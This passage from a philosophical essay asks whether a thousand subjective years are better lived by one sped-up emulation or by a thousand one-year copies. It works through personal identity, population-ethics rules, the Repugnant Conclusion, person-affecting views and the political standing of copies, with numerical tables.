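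Nobody knows how quickly an emulation's connections would fade, but a made-up rate shows what is at stake. Suppose half of them disappear every fifty subjective years, so that the share left after t years is

c(t) = 2^(−t/50).

After a year, each copy has kept 98.6% of the original woman's memories, plans and traits. If the copies lose things independently, any two of them still have about 97% in common (0.986²). The fast mind has kept 25% after a century, 1.6% after three centuries and about a millionth by the end. Two copies a year after the split are much more alike than the fast mind is to herself a few centuries apart. At any constant rate of fading, two copies have as much in common after one year as one person has with herself two years earlier.

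The calculation shows how closely the woman is connected, before the copying, to the people who will live the thousand years. It doesn't make the copies one person, because no copy remembers what another did in January or carries out another's plans. Parfit says that people who come from the same division can share a past self without being the same self as each other.

Suppose she cares about each future year in proportion to its connection to her as she is now, and adds up the years of different copies. The fast mind's life is then worth

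∫₀¹⁰⁰⁰ c(t) dt

to her, and the copies are worth a thousand times the same integral from 0 to 1. The results depend on the rate of fading:

| Half of the connections fade every | Share left after 1,000 years | Weighted years, fast mind | Weighted years, thousand copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | almost none | 29 | 983 |
| 50 years | 0.0001% | 72 | 993 |
| 200 years | 3% | 280 | 998 |
| 500 years | 25% | 541 | 999 |

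Parfit would think this too crude. He says that the value of a relation to a future person also depends on what that person is like, and that losing his own laziness and fear of flying would be an improvement. Continuity also counts, and it holds for the whole thousand years. If half of the woman's connections faded every fifty years and she gave continuity and connectedness equal weight, she would value the fast life at 536 years and the copies at 997.

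These figures concern only what she has reason to want for herself. The fast mind's nine-hundredth year will be as enjoyable as the first for whoever lives it. But the figures weaken the intuition that makes the long life so attractive, which is that *I* would get all thousand years.

She could try to hold her life together by remembering it. Perry (2013), in *Deconstructing Deathism*, worries that a person's first century will become a tiny part of everything an immortal remembers, and suggests a schedule for reviewing old memories. Of the time set aside for this, century n gets the fraction

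c × (1/(n + c − 1) − 1/(n + c)),

where c is here a constant that she chooses. If c is 10, the first century gets about 9% of the time and the tenth still gets 2.6%. If she spends a tenth of her life remembering, she can give her first century about three days a year. This would preserve memories better than it preserved desires, since someone can remember being in love without being in love any more.

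Remembering everything might make her bored. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that anyone who keeps the same character will eventually use up all the experiences that suit it. Greene replies that repetition is boring only if we remember it, so a mind whose memories gradually fade could enjoy the same restaurant again a few hundred years later. That answers the worry about boredom, but the mind would lose the connections that Perry wants to keep. A very long life needs some compromise between avoiding boredom and keeping those connections, while a copy with only one year to live can remember nearly all of it without getting bored.

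Or she might change too little. Older people often find it harder to learn new skills. An emulation's neurons needn't age, but if experience makes minds less flexible, she could be very resistant to change by age 1,030. Her operator could go back to a younger saved version, but that version would lack everything she had learned since.

### Merging the copies

Hanson's wide life ends with a merger, which gives the copies' knowledge to one person. A commenter who programs for a living doubted that this would be easy. After he and a colleague worked separately on the same code for four hours, he found the conflicts between their versions astonishing, and no software could fix them automatically.

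Two people who merge may have incompatible opinions as well as incompatible memories. Parfit calls such a merger fusion, and imagines fusing with another person. Parfit admires Palladio and plans to visit Venice, while the other person admires Giotto and plans to visit Padua, which is nearby, so the resulting person can do both. But Parfit also loves Wagner and votes Socialist, while the other person hates Wagner and votes Conservative. Opposite preferences of equal strength cancel out, leaving "a tone-deaf floating voter". Parfit thinks that fusion, like marriage, could turn out very well or very badly.

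Copies would start with much more in common than these two men, but after a year some might have changed religion or fallen in love. A thousand copies also make 499,500 pairs who could disagree, compared with 45 among Hanson's ten. Merging the copies every night would keep their differences small, but it would also make their lives less varied, which is a drawback for anyone who discounts repeated experiences.

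Another objection in the comments is that remembering something isn't the same as living through it. If somebody pricks your copy's finger, the memory you get later hurts much less than the pinprick did. That is true, but the copy felt the pinprick, and its pain counts whether or not anyone remembers it. The wide life would contain 110 years of experience even if the merger failed. Merging affects what one person can know and remember, and whether the copies' lives have to end.

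### A thousand endings

If the operator switches everything off after a year, one life ends under the fast plan and a thousand end under the copying plan. Whether the second outcome is worse, and by how much, depends on why death is bad. If death is bad only because it deprives people of a good future, the two outcomes are equally bad, because another year of running the computers would have given the fast mind a thousand more years of experience and the thousand copies one more year each.

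But some of the harm may come with every death, regardless of how much future it cuts off. Suppose that everyone spends their last subjective week in dread. The 1,000 copies would spend a total of about nineteen years in dread, or nearly 2% of their lives. The fast mind would spend one week in dread out of more than 52,000. More generally, if each death does as much harm as D good years do good, the fast mind's life is worth 1,000 − D good years, and the copies' lives are together worth 1,000 × (1 − D). When D is 1, the copies' lives have no net value, while the fast mind's life loses 0.1% of its value.

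The number of endings is therefore one of the best reasons to prefer the fast mind, but the operator can reduce it. If the copies were saved and restarted later, they would have had a long sleep instead of dying, and a successful merger would let one person go on with all their memories. If only one copy has to stop, she can take some comfort from Parfit's view, because the woman she was a year ago still has 999 close successors, though nobody will remember the year she has lived since the split.

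Accidents affect the two plans differently, even though the expected loss is the same. Suppose that each machine has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at a random moment in the year, independently of the others. The single fast mind then has a 1% chance of losing about 500 subjective years, while about ten of the copies can be expected to lose half a year each. The expected loss is five subjective years either way. With copies, some people will almost certainly die, but it is practically impossible that everyone will. This is what Hanson meant when he said that the wide life makes it easier to prevent your death, and the wide life should appeal to a woman whose main concern is that somebody like her survives.

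### Waiting for a reply

A mind running at a thousand times normal speed would find it hard to stay in touch with her friends. If a friend takes one second to answer a question, for her the wait feels like nearly seventeen minutes. She could write to hundreds of people and deal with their answers as they came in, but she could never have an ordinary conversation with any of them.

The copies have a similar problem if they all want to spend time with the same person. A husband who is awake for sixteen hours a day could give each of a thousand copies of his wife less than a minute a day. Under either plan, one year of his attention has to cover a thousand years of her experience. But the copies can make other friends and talk to them normally, while the fast mind has the same difficulty with everyone who lives at human speed.

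She could slow down to normal speed for an hour a day to see people. This would take about as much of her subjective time as a daily phone call at full speed, but without the long waits. However, she would live for more than two and a half years between visits, so she would need notes to recall a conversation her friends remembered from the day before.

Other fast minds would be better company, but only if their computers were close to hers. Light takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and back, which someone at s = 1,000 would experience as more than two minutes. To keep the pause in a conversation below a fifth of a subjective second, her friends' computers would have to be within about 30 kilometres of hers. A group of fast minds in one data centre could marry, argue and play in orchestras at their own pace. But if the computers can support only a thousand subjective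 years per calendar year, each companion would slow her down. Ten minds sharing the hardware equally would each live only a hundred subjective years per calendar year.

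## A thousand years in one life or in a thousand lives

A woman choosing between a long life and a wide one can ask which would be better for her, but an operator about to create new minds can't ask this, because there is nobody yet for either plan to be better for. Suppose the operator must choose between the two plans in the standard comparison, the minds have no earlier life, and any copies diverge immediately. Suppose also that every subjective year contains one unit of welfare, everything stops when the calendar year ends, and nobody else exists.

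If speed and copying both multiply experience in full, each plan produces 1,000 units, either in one life or spread over a thousand.

### Four ways to value a population

Let n be the number of minds and wᵢ the lifetime welfare of the ith mind. Four well-known kinds of rule for valuing a population give these results:

| View | Value of a population | One fast mind | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|---|
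| Total | Σ wᵢ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average | (Σ wᵢ)/n | 1,000 | 1 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | Σ (wᵢ − 0.5) | 999.5 | 500 |
| Priority, using square roots | Σ √wᵢ | 31.6 | 1,000 |

We can compare numbers within a row but not between rows, since each rule has its own scale.

On the total view, a population is better the greater its total welfare, regardless of who has it. This gives the operator no reason to prefer one life of a thousand years to a thousand lives of one year each, if both contain the same total welfare.

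The average view, as Parfit (2004) states it in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, says that, other things being equal, it is better if people's lives go better on average. Both plans have the same total, so the fast mind ranks higher only because we divide that total by 1 instead of 1,000, which is a strange reason to prefer it. The average view also ranks one fast mind with 1,000 units above a million fast minds with 999 units each. Parfit's own example is that, on this view, it could be best if only Norwegians had children in future.

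The average view also makes the operator's choice depend on everybody else. If there are B other people with an average lifetime welfare of m, the overall average is

(Bm + 1,000)/(B + 1)

with the fast mind and

(Bm + 1,000)/(B + 1,000)

with the copies. For a million other people at 80 units each, these come to 80.0009 and 79.92. For eight billion such people, the two averages differ by about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. The fast mind still ranks higher, but the copies, who had perfectly good lives, now lower the average, so the rule implies that it would be better not to create them.

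If the other people are miserable enough to make the total negative, the ranking reverses, because dividing a negative total among more minds brings the average closer to zero. With a million people at −10 each, a thousand copies raise the average about eleven times as much as the fast mind does. The misery of strangers does not seem to be a good reason to prefer copies to speed.

The critical-level view gives a life positive value only if its lifetime welfare exceeds some level k above zero. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius examines a version defended by John Broome and shows that it always favours concentrating a given amount of welfare in as few people as possible, because it subtracts k once for every life. If k is 0.5, the view subtracts 0.5 from the value of the one fast mind and 500 from the value of the thousand copies. The average view works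 much like a critical-level view when the number of other lives, B, is large. Adding a life with welfare w then changes the overall average by roughly (w − m)/B, where m is everybody else's average, so m acts as the critical level.

A critical level of 0.5 is low, and higher levels reduce the value of the copies much further. If k is 2, the fast mind is worth 998 and the copies are together worth −1,000. If k equals forty good years, the copies are worth −39,000. Arrhenius objects that a rule of this kind can rank miserable lives above happy ones, which he calls the Sadistic Conclusion. With k at 2, creating one tormented mind with a lifetime welfare of −900 is worth −902, so it would be better than creating a thousand happy copies. He takes this to be a decisive reason to reject the view. The objection is especially damaging here because any critical level based on an ordinary human lifespan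 gives negative value to happy lives that last only a year.

The priority view holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Richard Yetter Chappell uses it in the blog post *Num Nums* (2021) to explain why we may be unmoved by a utility monster that already has enormous welfare, yet think that relieving a monster with immensely negative welfare is worth some loss to others. One way to quantify the idea is to take the square root of the welfare in each life. The first unit in a life then counts for 1 and the thousandth for about 0.016, so the later centuries of the fast mind's life add very little.

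If we apply this rule to the creation of new minds, a thousand copies that each ran for less than nine hours would count for as much as the fast mind's whole millennium. Each copy would have about 0.001 units, and 1,000 × √0.001 is 31.6, which is also the fast mind's score. But a supporter of the priority view can say that it tells us whom to help among people who exist whatever we do. A copy that the operator never creates isn't badly off, so it has no claim to priority. The 1,000 in the bottom row of the table is therefore rather weak evidence for making copies.

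### Counting moments instead of lives

Every disagreement in the table comes from treating a whole life as the unit. We could instead apply the same rules to each subjective year, so that a year is what has an average, a critical level or a priority. Or we could divide the fast mind's life into centuries, as someone might who thinks that a very long life contains successive selves. Or we could count all the copies as one person who has a thousand streams of experience. Each cell gives the fast mind's value and then the copies':

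| View | Whole lives | Centuries | Subjective years | All copies one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Average | 1,000 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 999.5 / 500 | 995 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 999.5 / 999.5 |
| Priority | 31.6 / 1,000 | 100 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 31.6 / 31.6 |

The gaps are smaller with centuries and disappear in the last two columns. The years must be subjective, because in a year of clock time the fast mind has 1,000 units and each copy has one. Using clock years would bring back every difference in the first column.

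Thornley describes a choice that can depend on where one life stops and another starts. Somebody can create either Tut* or Bukayo. Tut* will have a good life and may or may not be a continuation of an earlier person called Tut. Bukayo is a new person and will have a slightly better life. On the total view, it is better to create Bukayo. On a critical-level view, it is better to create Tut* if this would resume Tut's life, because no new person is created and k is not subtracted a second time. If it would not resume Tut's life, it is better to create Bukayo. So two people could agree about everything Tut* and Bukayo will experience and still disagree about which to create, because they disagree about personal identity.

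### Counting people who divide

It is even less clear how many lives to count when the copies are of somebody who already has a past. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) start from a view they call Multiple Occupancy, which David Lewis and several other philosophers have defended. On this view, if one person is going to divide into two, there are already two people, who share a body and every experience until the division. The view is attractive because it lets each later person be the same person as somebody earlier, without making two different people identical to each other.

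Combining Multiple Occupancy with the idea that we should add up the welfare of persons gives odd results. Suppose six friends are sharing a cherry pie cut into six slices. A person's first slice gives 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the friends will divide into a hundred people next week. According to Multiple Occupancy, a hundred people are already sitting in that friend's chair. If each friend gets one slice, 105 people get 32 units each, a total of 3,360. If the friend who will divide gets the whole pie, a hundred people get 63 units each, a total of 6,300, so it seems the other five friends should get none.

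The same method would distort the comparison between speed and copies. Suppose the operator starts with a thirty-year-old woman, and each year of life is worth one unit. If she becomes a fast mind and lives another thousand years, her lifetime total is 1,030. If she becomes a thousand copies that each live one more year, Multiple Occupancy implies that a thousand people lived through her first thirty years, so each has 31 units and the total is 31,000. The difference comes from counting the same thirty years a thousand times instead of once.

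The fast mind might also count as several people on Lewis's view. He imagined a man called Methuselah who lives for 969 years and changes completely every 137. Briggs and Nolan point out that if two stages of his life belong to the same person only when they are within 137 years of each other, every 137-year stretch is a separate person, even when stretches overlap. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people attend his three-hundredth birthday party. Two guests with ordinary lifespans, Bill and Ted, would then make no difference to the average, so making them both work miserably in a mine for years would be justified if it gave Methuselah a diamond he slightly enjoys.

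In another of their cases, a hospital has a machine that divides patients and leaves the resulting people in pain. Suppose you have a week to live and your life so far has been worth 80 units. After one division, each of the two people would suffer 39 units' worth of pain before dying. Their lifetime totals would be 41 each, or 82 together, so dividing you would count as an improvement even though both people would be much worse off than you would have been.

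Briggs and Nolan think the more promising response for someone who wants to maximise welfare is to measure the welfare of person-stages, the short temporal slices that make up a life. Your 80 good units then count once, the two lots of pain reduce the total to 2, and the machine stays off. The thirty-year-old woman's total is 1,030 under either plan.

This conflicts with the philosopher David Velleman's view that a life that begins in misery and ends in contentment is better than the same life in reverse, even if the individual stages are equally good. Briggs and Nolan suggest that we may be imagining the improving life as happier than described, or that how well off someone is at one time depends partly on other times in their life.

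Noonan's *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* defends Multiple Occupancy against another ethical objection, made by Jacob Ross. But someone can accept Multiple Occupancy as an account of identity without counting a shared pleasure a thousand times. Measuring stages seems the better method for digital minds, because their operators can divide them at will. It also removes most of the reason to think that the number of lives matters in itself.

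### A very long, mildly pleasant life

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living, because its total welfare would be greater. In Parfit's example, the people in the larger population never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes".

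Parfit then asks the same question about one person, who could live either another hundred years of extremely high quality (the Century of Ecstasy) or forever with nothing but muzak and potatoes (the Drab Eternity). If every drab day is worth the same small amount to him, the eternity is eventually worth more than the century. Parfit thinks the century would still be better for him, and many people agree.

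Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, explains that the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of wonderful human life with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart held that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough, and at some length a million times better. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, calls this the Single Life Repugnant Conclusion, and argues more generally that adding up is often a deeply implausible way to value a life. Arrhenius (2021), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, lists McTaggart among the early sources of the version about populations.

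In a passage from *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) that BLTC Research reproduces online, Roger Crisp imagines a soul waiting to be given a life. An angel offers it a choice between the life of the composer Haydn, who will be successful and cheerful and die at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating in a warm bath while very drunk. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

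Suppose a drab year is worth 0.01 units. A mind that lives through 100,001 drab years has 1,000.01 units, slightly more than the operator's fast mind gets from its thousand good years. A computer running the mind at a million times normal speed could produce this life in about five weeks. All four rules, applied to whole lives, rank the drab mind higher. If 100,001 separate minds each lived one of these years instead, the average would be 0.01, and a critical level of 0.5 would give the population a value of about −49,000.

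The average and critical-level views block the Repugnant Conclusion only when the drab years are spread over many lives. If one person lives all those years, the conclusion technically doesn't apply, because nobody's lifetime welfare is low, but every hour is still just as drab. Anyone who finds the long life as unappealing as the huge population should suspect that the problem is the quality of the hours.

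Kraut sets out four ways to resist McTaggart, and some of them have consequences for copies:

- An oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts, so today's pleasure and tomorrow's don't add up to anything for it. This makes the oyster much like a series of very brief minds. It doesn't help with a drab mind that remembers last week and looks forward to the next one.
- Mild pleasure stops being good for the oyster once it has had enough.
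- Each further day of pleasure adds something, but the amounts shrink so quickly that the total never passes a fixed limit.
- Some goods belong to a higher order than others, so that enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. A student who writes any number of C papers is still a worse student than one who writes a smaller number of A papers.

If the value of good human years also had a limit within each life, the copies would have the advantage, because each new life starts again from zero. Suppose w years of experience are worth 100 × (1 − e^(−w/100)) to the person who has them. The fast mind's thousand years are then worth just under 100, and the thousand copies' single years are worth 995 in total. Kraut supposes only that human goods keep their value over a normal human lifespan, so it is unclear whether they would keep it through the last nine centuries of the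 fast mind's life.

He prefers the appeal to higher goods, and thinks it needs no further explanation because we know from experience what both mild pleasure and the best things in life are like. The appeal works equally well within one life and across many. Parfit applies it to populations under the name Perfectionism, on which a change that brings many people small benefits might still be for the worse if the world lost Mozart. He worries that good things lie on a fairly smooth scale, with Haydn a little below Mozart, other composers a little below Haydn, and muzak at the far end. That makes it hard to find a point where no amount of the slightly worse thing could make up for losing the slightly better one. Parfit admits that the view sometimes seems crazy to him.

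It isn't always easy to move from judgements about one life to judgements about many. James Griffin suggested that if we would rather live one life in a better world than any number of lives in a slightly worse one, we could rank the better world higher whatever their populations. Rendall argues that such rankings fail once we add new people, who have preferences of their own. Other arguments support moving from one life to many. In *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Nebel derives the Repugnant Conclusion from claims about what is good for one person under risk, including the claim that an extra chance of existing with a life worth living is good for someone. In *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, Francis (2023) reaches it without that claim. So we can't safely assume that judgements about single lives have no implications for populations.

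None of this favours either of the operator's two plans if their years really are of equal quality, though goods that take more than a year to achieve, like skill at the cello, would still favour the fast mind. This advantage is easier to see if we divide the thousand years into even shorter lives. The forum post *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion* begins with Alice living for 80 years, and suggests that it would be better for Alice and Bob to live for 79 years each. It then adds Charlie, takes another year from everyone, and continues until each person lives for a minute, or for one step of a computation.

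The total view doesn't support every step of this sequence. If each newcomer shortens everyone's life by a year, the total rises to 1,640 years, when forty people live 41 years each, and then falls back to 80, when eighty people live one year each. But an operator who could add many more minds at each step could keep the total rising. The thousand years could also be divided into nearly nine million lives of an hour each, with the same total welfare if every hour stayed as good. The hours couldn't stay as good, because an hour is too short to learn a trade or make a friend, and this is a better objection to very short lives than any rule about the number of people.

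### When the years are bad

A thousand years in a fast mind could be a punishment. The philosopher Rebecca Roache wrote the post *Enhanced punishment* after a British court gave a couple life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, for starving and beating a four-year-old boy to death. One future punishment she considers is uploading a convict's mind and running it a million times faster than normal. The convict would serve a thousand years in about eight and a half hours, at much less expense than keeping a body alive that long, and could spend the next few hours on centuries of rehabilitation.

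Roache later added a note saying that she doesn't advocate these punishments. She also doubts that we will ever know whether an upload is the convict or only a copy of someone who may have died in the scanner. One reader objected that a state that wanted punishments to match such crimes could already use whips and racks, and that Britain has decided against this.

We can compare this prison sentence with a thousand convicts serving one year each. To apply the earlier rules, we ignore what anyone deserves and treat all the prisoners as newly created minds whose every year is worth −1. Negative numbers have no real square roots, so the priority row now uses √(w + 1,000) − √1,000, which equals zero for a life with zero welfare and falls more and more steeply as welfare drops below zero.

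| View | One mind, a thousand bad years | A thousand minds, one bad year each | Better plan when years are good | Better plan when years are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −1,000 | −1,000 | equal | equal |
| Average | −1,000 | −1 | fast mind | copies |
| Critical level of 0.5 | −1,000.5 | −1,500 | fast mind | fast mind |
| Priority | −31.6 | −15.8 | copies | copies |

The new priority formula also favours copies when the years are good, by 15.8 to 13.1.

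Only the average view reverses its ranking, and only if nobody else exists. If there is also a large, happy population, total welfare is still positive, so the average is higher with one extra mind than with a thousand, and the average view favours putting the thousand years of misery in a single life.

The critical-level view favours the single sufferer in any case. *Life Extension versus Replacement* points out that it can do so even when the single life contains more suffering. One mind with 1,400 bad years gets −1,400.5, which is still better than the −1,500 for a thousand minds with one bad year each. This is hard to accept, and it results from the amount the view subtracts for each life, which doesn't depend on pain.

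Real convicts exist whatever the court decides. Suppose the same thousand people either share a thousand years in prison, or one of them serves all the years while the others have neutral lives. The number of lives no longer varies, so the total, average and critical-level views rank the two arrangements as equal. The priority view still gives −31.6 if one person serves all the years and −15.8 if they share them. Most of us would surely want them to share the years, and the priority view has a much better claim to explain why than it did with uncreated copies, because an actual person would be far worse off than everybody else.

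A court could also divide one convict into a thousand copies and imprison each for a year. Pummer, in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, imagines a man who murders an old lady, sincerely repents, and then divides. Many people think he should still be punished. It also seems that dividing can't increase the amount of punishment deserved, and that what one person deserves can't depend on whether somebody else exists. Pummer argues that these three beliefs are inconsistent. If the murderer deserved a thousand years, either each copy deserves a thousand, which makes a million in all, or each copy deserves less because the other 999 exist.

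### Adding pains across people

Some philosophers would reject every sum in the last table. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, says that suffering doesn't add up across people, so many people with minor headaches don't amount to anyone having a migraine. The psychologist Richard Ryder holds a similar view, painism, and judges how bad a situation is by the pain of whoever suffers most. By that standard, the thousand-year sentence is a thousand times worse than a thousand one-year sentences. But it is also a thousand times worse than a billion one-year sentences, and someone who had already imprisoned one innocent person for a year could imprison a billion more for a year each without making the situation worse.

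Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that we already understand sums of suffering within one life. He might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for him than a single migraine, meaning only that he would suffer more. If fifty people each had one equally bad headache, there would be about as much suffering as if he had all fifty, in the same sense of the word. The claim is only that fifty headaches together could be as bad as a migraine, not that they are a migraine.

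Parfit also finds Taurek's thought in a passage by C. S. Lewis. If you and I each have a toothache of intensity x, Lewis says, nobody in the room is suffering 2x, so there is no such thing as a sum of suffering. Parfit asks why, if one person must feel the sum, we shouldn't also require that they feel it at a single time. If we did, even terrible pain would hardly matter if it was short enough, and a long pain would be no worse than a short one.

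This reply is especially strong in the case of the fast convict. The convict never feels a thousand years of misery at once, and neither does any of the thousand prisoners. Someone who refuses to add the prisoners' years because nobody feels them all together has to explain why we may add the convict's. The convict in year 900 may remember the first 899 and despair, but that would make the year worse than −1, and we should then give that year a lower value instead of giving up addition.

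We can still think that the single convict should come first. Parfit suggests that the urgency of a person's claim on us needn't match the badness of the outcome. A rescuer might be able to cancel either the thousand-year sentence or 1,001 one-year sentences. Cancelling the one-year sentences would prevent slightly more suffering, but each of those prisoners would lose only a year if not rescued, while the convict would lose a thousand. A rescuer who chose the convict for that reason could still agree that the 1,001 sentences were worse in total.

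## Giving an existing mind more speed or creating new copies

The operator's choice changes if one of the minds already exists. Suppose an emulation called Ruth runs at normal speed and asks to run faster. The operator has enough spare hardware for another 999 subjective years per calendar year. It could raise Ruth's speed to 1,000 times normal, or leave her at normal speed and run 999 copies of her at that speed too. As before, the copies diverge immediately, each subjective year is worth one unit of welfare, and all the minds stop running after one calendar year.

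Both plans produce 1,000 units. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that an existing mind can receive the gains from running faster. This makes speed especially relevant to person-affecting views, on which making people better off matters but creating a happy new person isn't in itself a benefit. The blog post *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) adds that people who hold such views can't ignore the far future, because faster thought and longer lives could one day give people alive now an enormous number of subjective years.

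### What person-affecting views recommend

A strict person-affecting view counts only the welfare of people who will exist whatever the operator does. If the copies are new people, their welfare doesn't count. The speed-up is then worth 1,000, and copying is worth 1, for the year Ruth would have had anyway.

On a weaker view, new people count, but existing people count more. If a unit of welfare counts k times as much when it goes to Ruth, the speed-up is worth 1,000k and copying is worth k + 999, so the speed-up is better whenever k is greater than 1. But copying might take less hardware than speeding Ruth up. If the hardware for one extra year of Ruth's life could support r years of copies' lives, copying would be better whenever r was greater than k.

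The strict view ignores new people's suffering as well as their happiness, so it gives the operator no reason against creating 999 copies who live in torment. Asymmetric views avoid this problem by counting new people's suffering but not their happiness. However, they can make copying look worse than leaving the hardware idle. Suppose one copy in a hundred has a miserable year worth −5. The expected suffering is about 50 units, so copying is worth about −49, even though 99% of the copies would be glad to exist.

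Shulman and Bostrom mention another asymmetric view, on which we must keep the total welfare of the future above zero. On this view, happy copies could be worth creating to make up for misery elsewhere, but Ruth's extra centuries would presumably make up for just as much.

These views also differ about what the operator may do. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley calls a view "hard" if it forbids creating happy people whenever this leaves an existing person worse off than she could have been. A hard view requires the operator to speed Ruth up. A "soft" view lets the operator create the copies if their lives are good enough, but never requires it.

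Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict view, because it gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that someone can think it is neutral to create happy people without thinking that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. That seems right, and it applies to Ruth's case. Climate policy affects how well off the people of 2100 will be, whoever they are, while the operator is deciding how many people there will be, so we can care about everyone who will live in 2100 and still see no benefit in adding 999 people to a data centre.

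### Whether a copy benefits its original

In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the person copied. If the copies' years count as Ruth's own, the person-affecting case against copying her disappears:

| View | Speed-up | Copies, if they are new people | Copies, if their years are Ruth's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
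| Strict person-affecting | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Existing people count double | 2,000 | 1,001 | 2,000 |
| Asymmetric, all lives good | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

We can't always tell which run is Ruth and which are new by checking which one stayed on the original machine, though that may seem the obvious test. The operator could pause her, erase that machine and start a thousand runs on new ones, and then no run would have a better claim than the rest to be Ruth. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that moving to another computer can give a digital mind everything it wants from survival. If they are right, staying on the same machine can't be very important.

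Even if the copies' years count as Ruth's, it may be wrong to add them together. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen compare one upload of a person running for four years with two uploads running for three years each. If years add up across uploads, having two is better for her, because she gets six years instead of four. If dividing is worth the same as an even chance of becoming either upload, having one is better, because dividing is worth only three years to her.

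As with Lefty and Righty, adding a one-year upload to the four-year one can't make things worse for Ruth. Gustafsson and Kosonen then change the years from four and one to three each. This seems better still, since the first upload loses one year and the second gains two. But it is an improvement only if years gained by one upload can make up for years lost by the other, which someone who rejects adding up may well deny. If gains to one can't make up for losses to the other, Ruth could gain 999 years from the speed-up and little or nothing from the copies.

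Thornley argues that person-affecting views face problems whether or not they count copies as new people. Suppose Anna can have a life worth 80, or a life worth 70 that ends when she divides into two people, whose lives are worth 100 each. If those two count as new people, a hard person-affecting view forbids the division, although it seems better for Anna and good for everyone else. If they count as existing people, the view has the same problems as the total view. It can require us to divide people with wonderful lives into huge crowds whose lives are barely worth living. It can also require the operator to run a happy copy of Ruth instead of relieving another emulation's pain, if the copy's happiness would slightly outweigh that pain.

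Thornley concludes that we have little reason to prefer person-affecting views to impersonal ones. Even if he is wrong, copying Ruth is at best as good as speeding her up on person-affecting views, provided the two cost the same and her later years stay as good as her first.

Copies also have to start from Ruth's current state to benefit her. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that replicas made from an old scan don't continue the person as she is after the scan. If the operator starts 999 copies from last year's backup, they share Ruth's past up to the backup but don't continue the life of the Ruth who has lived through the year since.

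The same is true of fresh copies as soon as they start running. At nine o'clock, Ruth may welcome them as extra life for herself. By five past nine, each Ruth, including the one on the original machine, gets nothing more from the others and would gain if the operator shut them down and gave her their hardware.

Once copies exist, even a strict person-affecting view counts their welfare in full. An operator who asks permission to make copies may therefore get a different answer from one who makes them first and then asks for the hardware to keep them running.

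### One large claim or many small ones

The forum post's objection that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individuals with groups matters beyond the definition of a super-beneficiary. A huge population of digital minds would have a lot of total welfare, but it wouldn't necessarily be unusually good at turning resources into welfare. A country of a billion people has more total welfare than a country of a million, even if a loaf of bread does each person the same amount of good.

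Speeding up a mind gives one individual a very large claim, while copying it gives many individuals ordinary claims. Suppose that, because of a power shortage, either the emulations will stop for a calendar day that they can't make up later, or a human called Omar will lose a month of his life. If Ruth is running at a thousand times normal speed, she would lose 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. If a thousand copies of her are running at normal speed instead, each would lose one day.

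Anyone who adds up losses across people will protect the emulations in both cases, since 1,000 days is more than a month. Someone who compares people one at a time, as Taurek might, will protect Ruth from losing 2.7 years, but will protect Omar from losing a month if the alternative is that a thousand copies lose a day each. So a fast mind can outweigh a human even if the number of people affected doesn't matter.

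Caviola and Saad asked experts what share of digital welfare would belong, after ten years, to minds with over a thousand times the human capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%, but some much higher answers raised the mean to 23.1%. Experts who expected a small share thought, for example, that companies would prefer many cheap systems, or that welfare might not keep pace with computing power. Some on the other side pointed out that fast hardware could let a mind have pleasures of ordinary intensity at a much higher rate.

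These answers give little information about how fast digital minds will run. By this definition, a mind with ordinary human feelings would need to run at more than a thousand times normal speed to be a super-beneficiary on speed alone, so a world full of such minds running at a hundred times normal speed would contain no super-beneficiaries.

### Votes and stipends

If the computers stay on for longer than a year, Ruth and her copies will need a place in institutions designed for humans. Under "one person, one vote", a thousand copies of Ruth would have a thousand votes in each election, while a single Ruth running a thousand times faster would have one vote and wait 4,000 subjective years between elections held every four years. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about democracy among emulations, asks what should become of that rule. Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds could become an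 enormous majority and take control of taxes, benefits and property law.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest thinking about what we would do if humans could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates. They later suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might get less political power than similar minds, to remove the incentive to make them.

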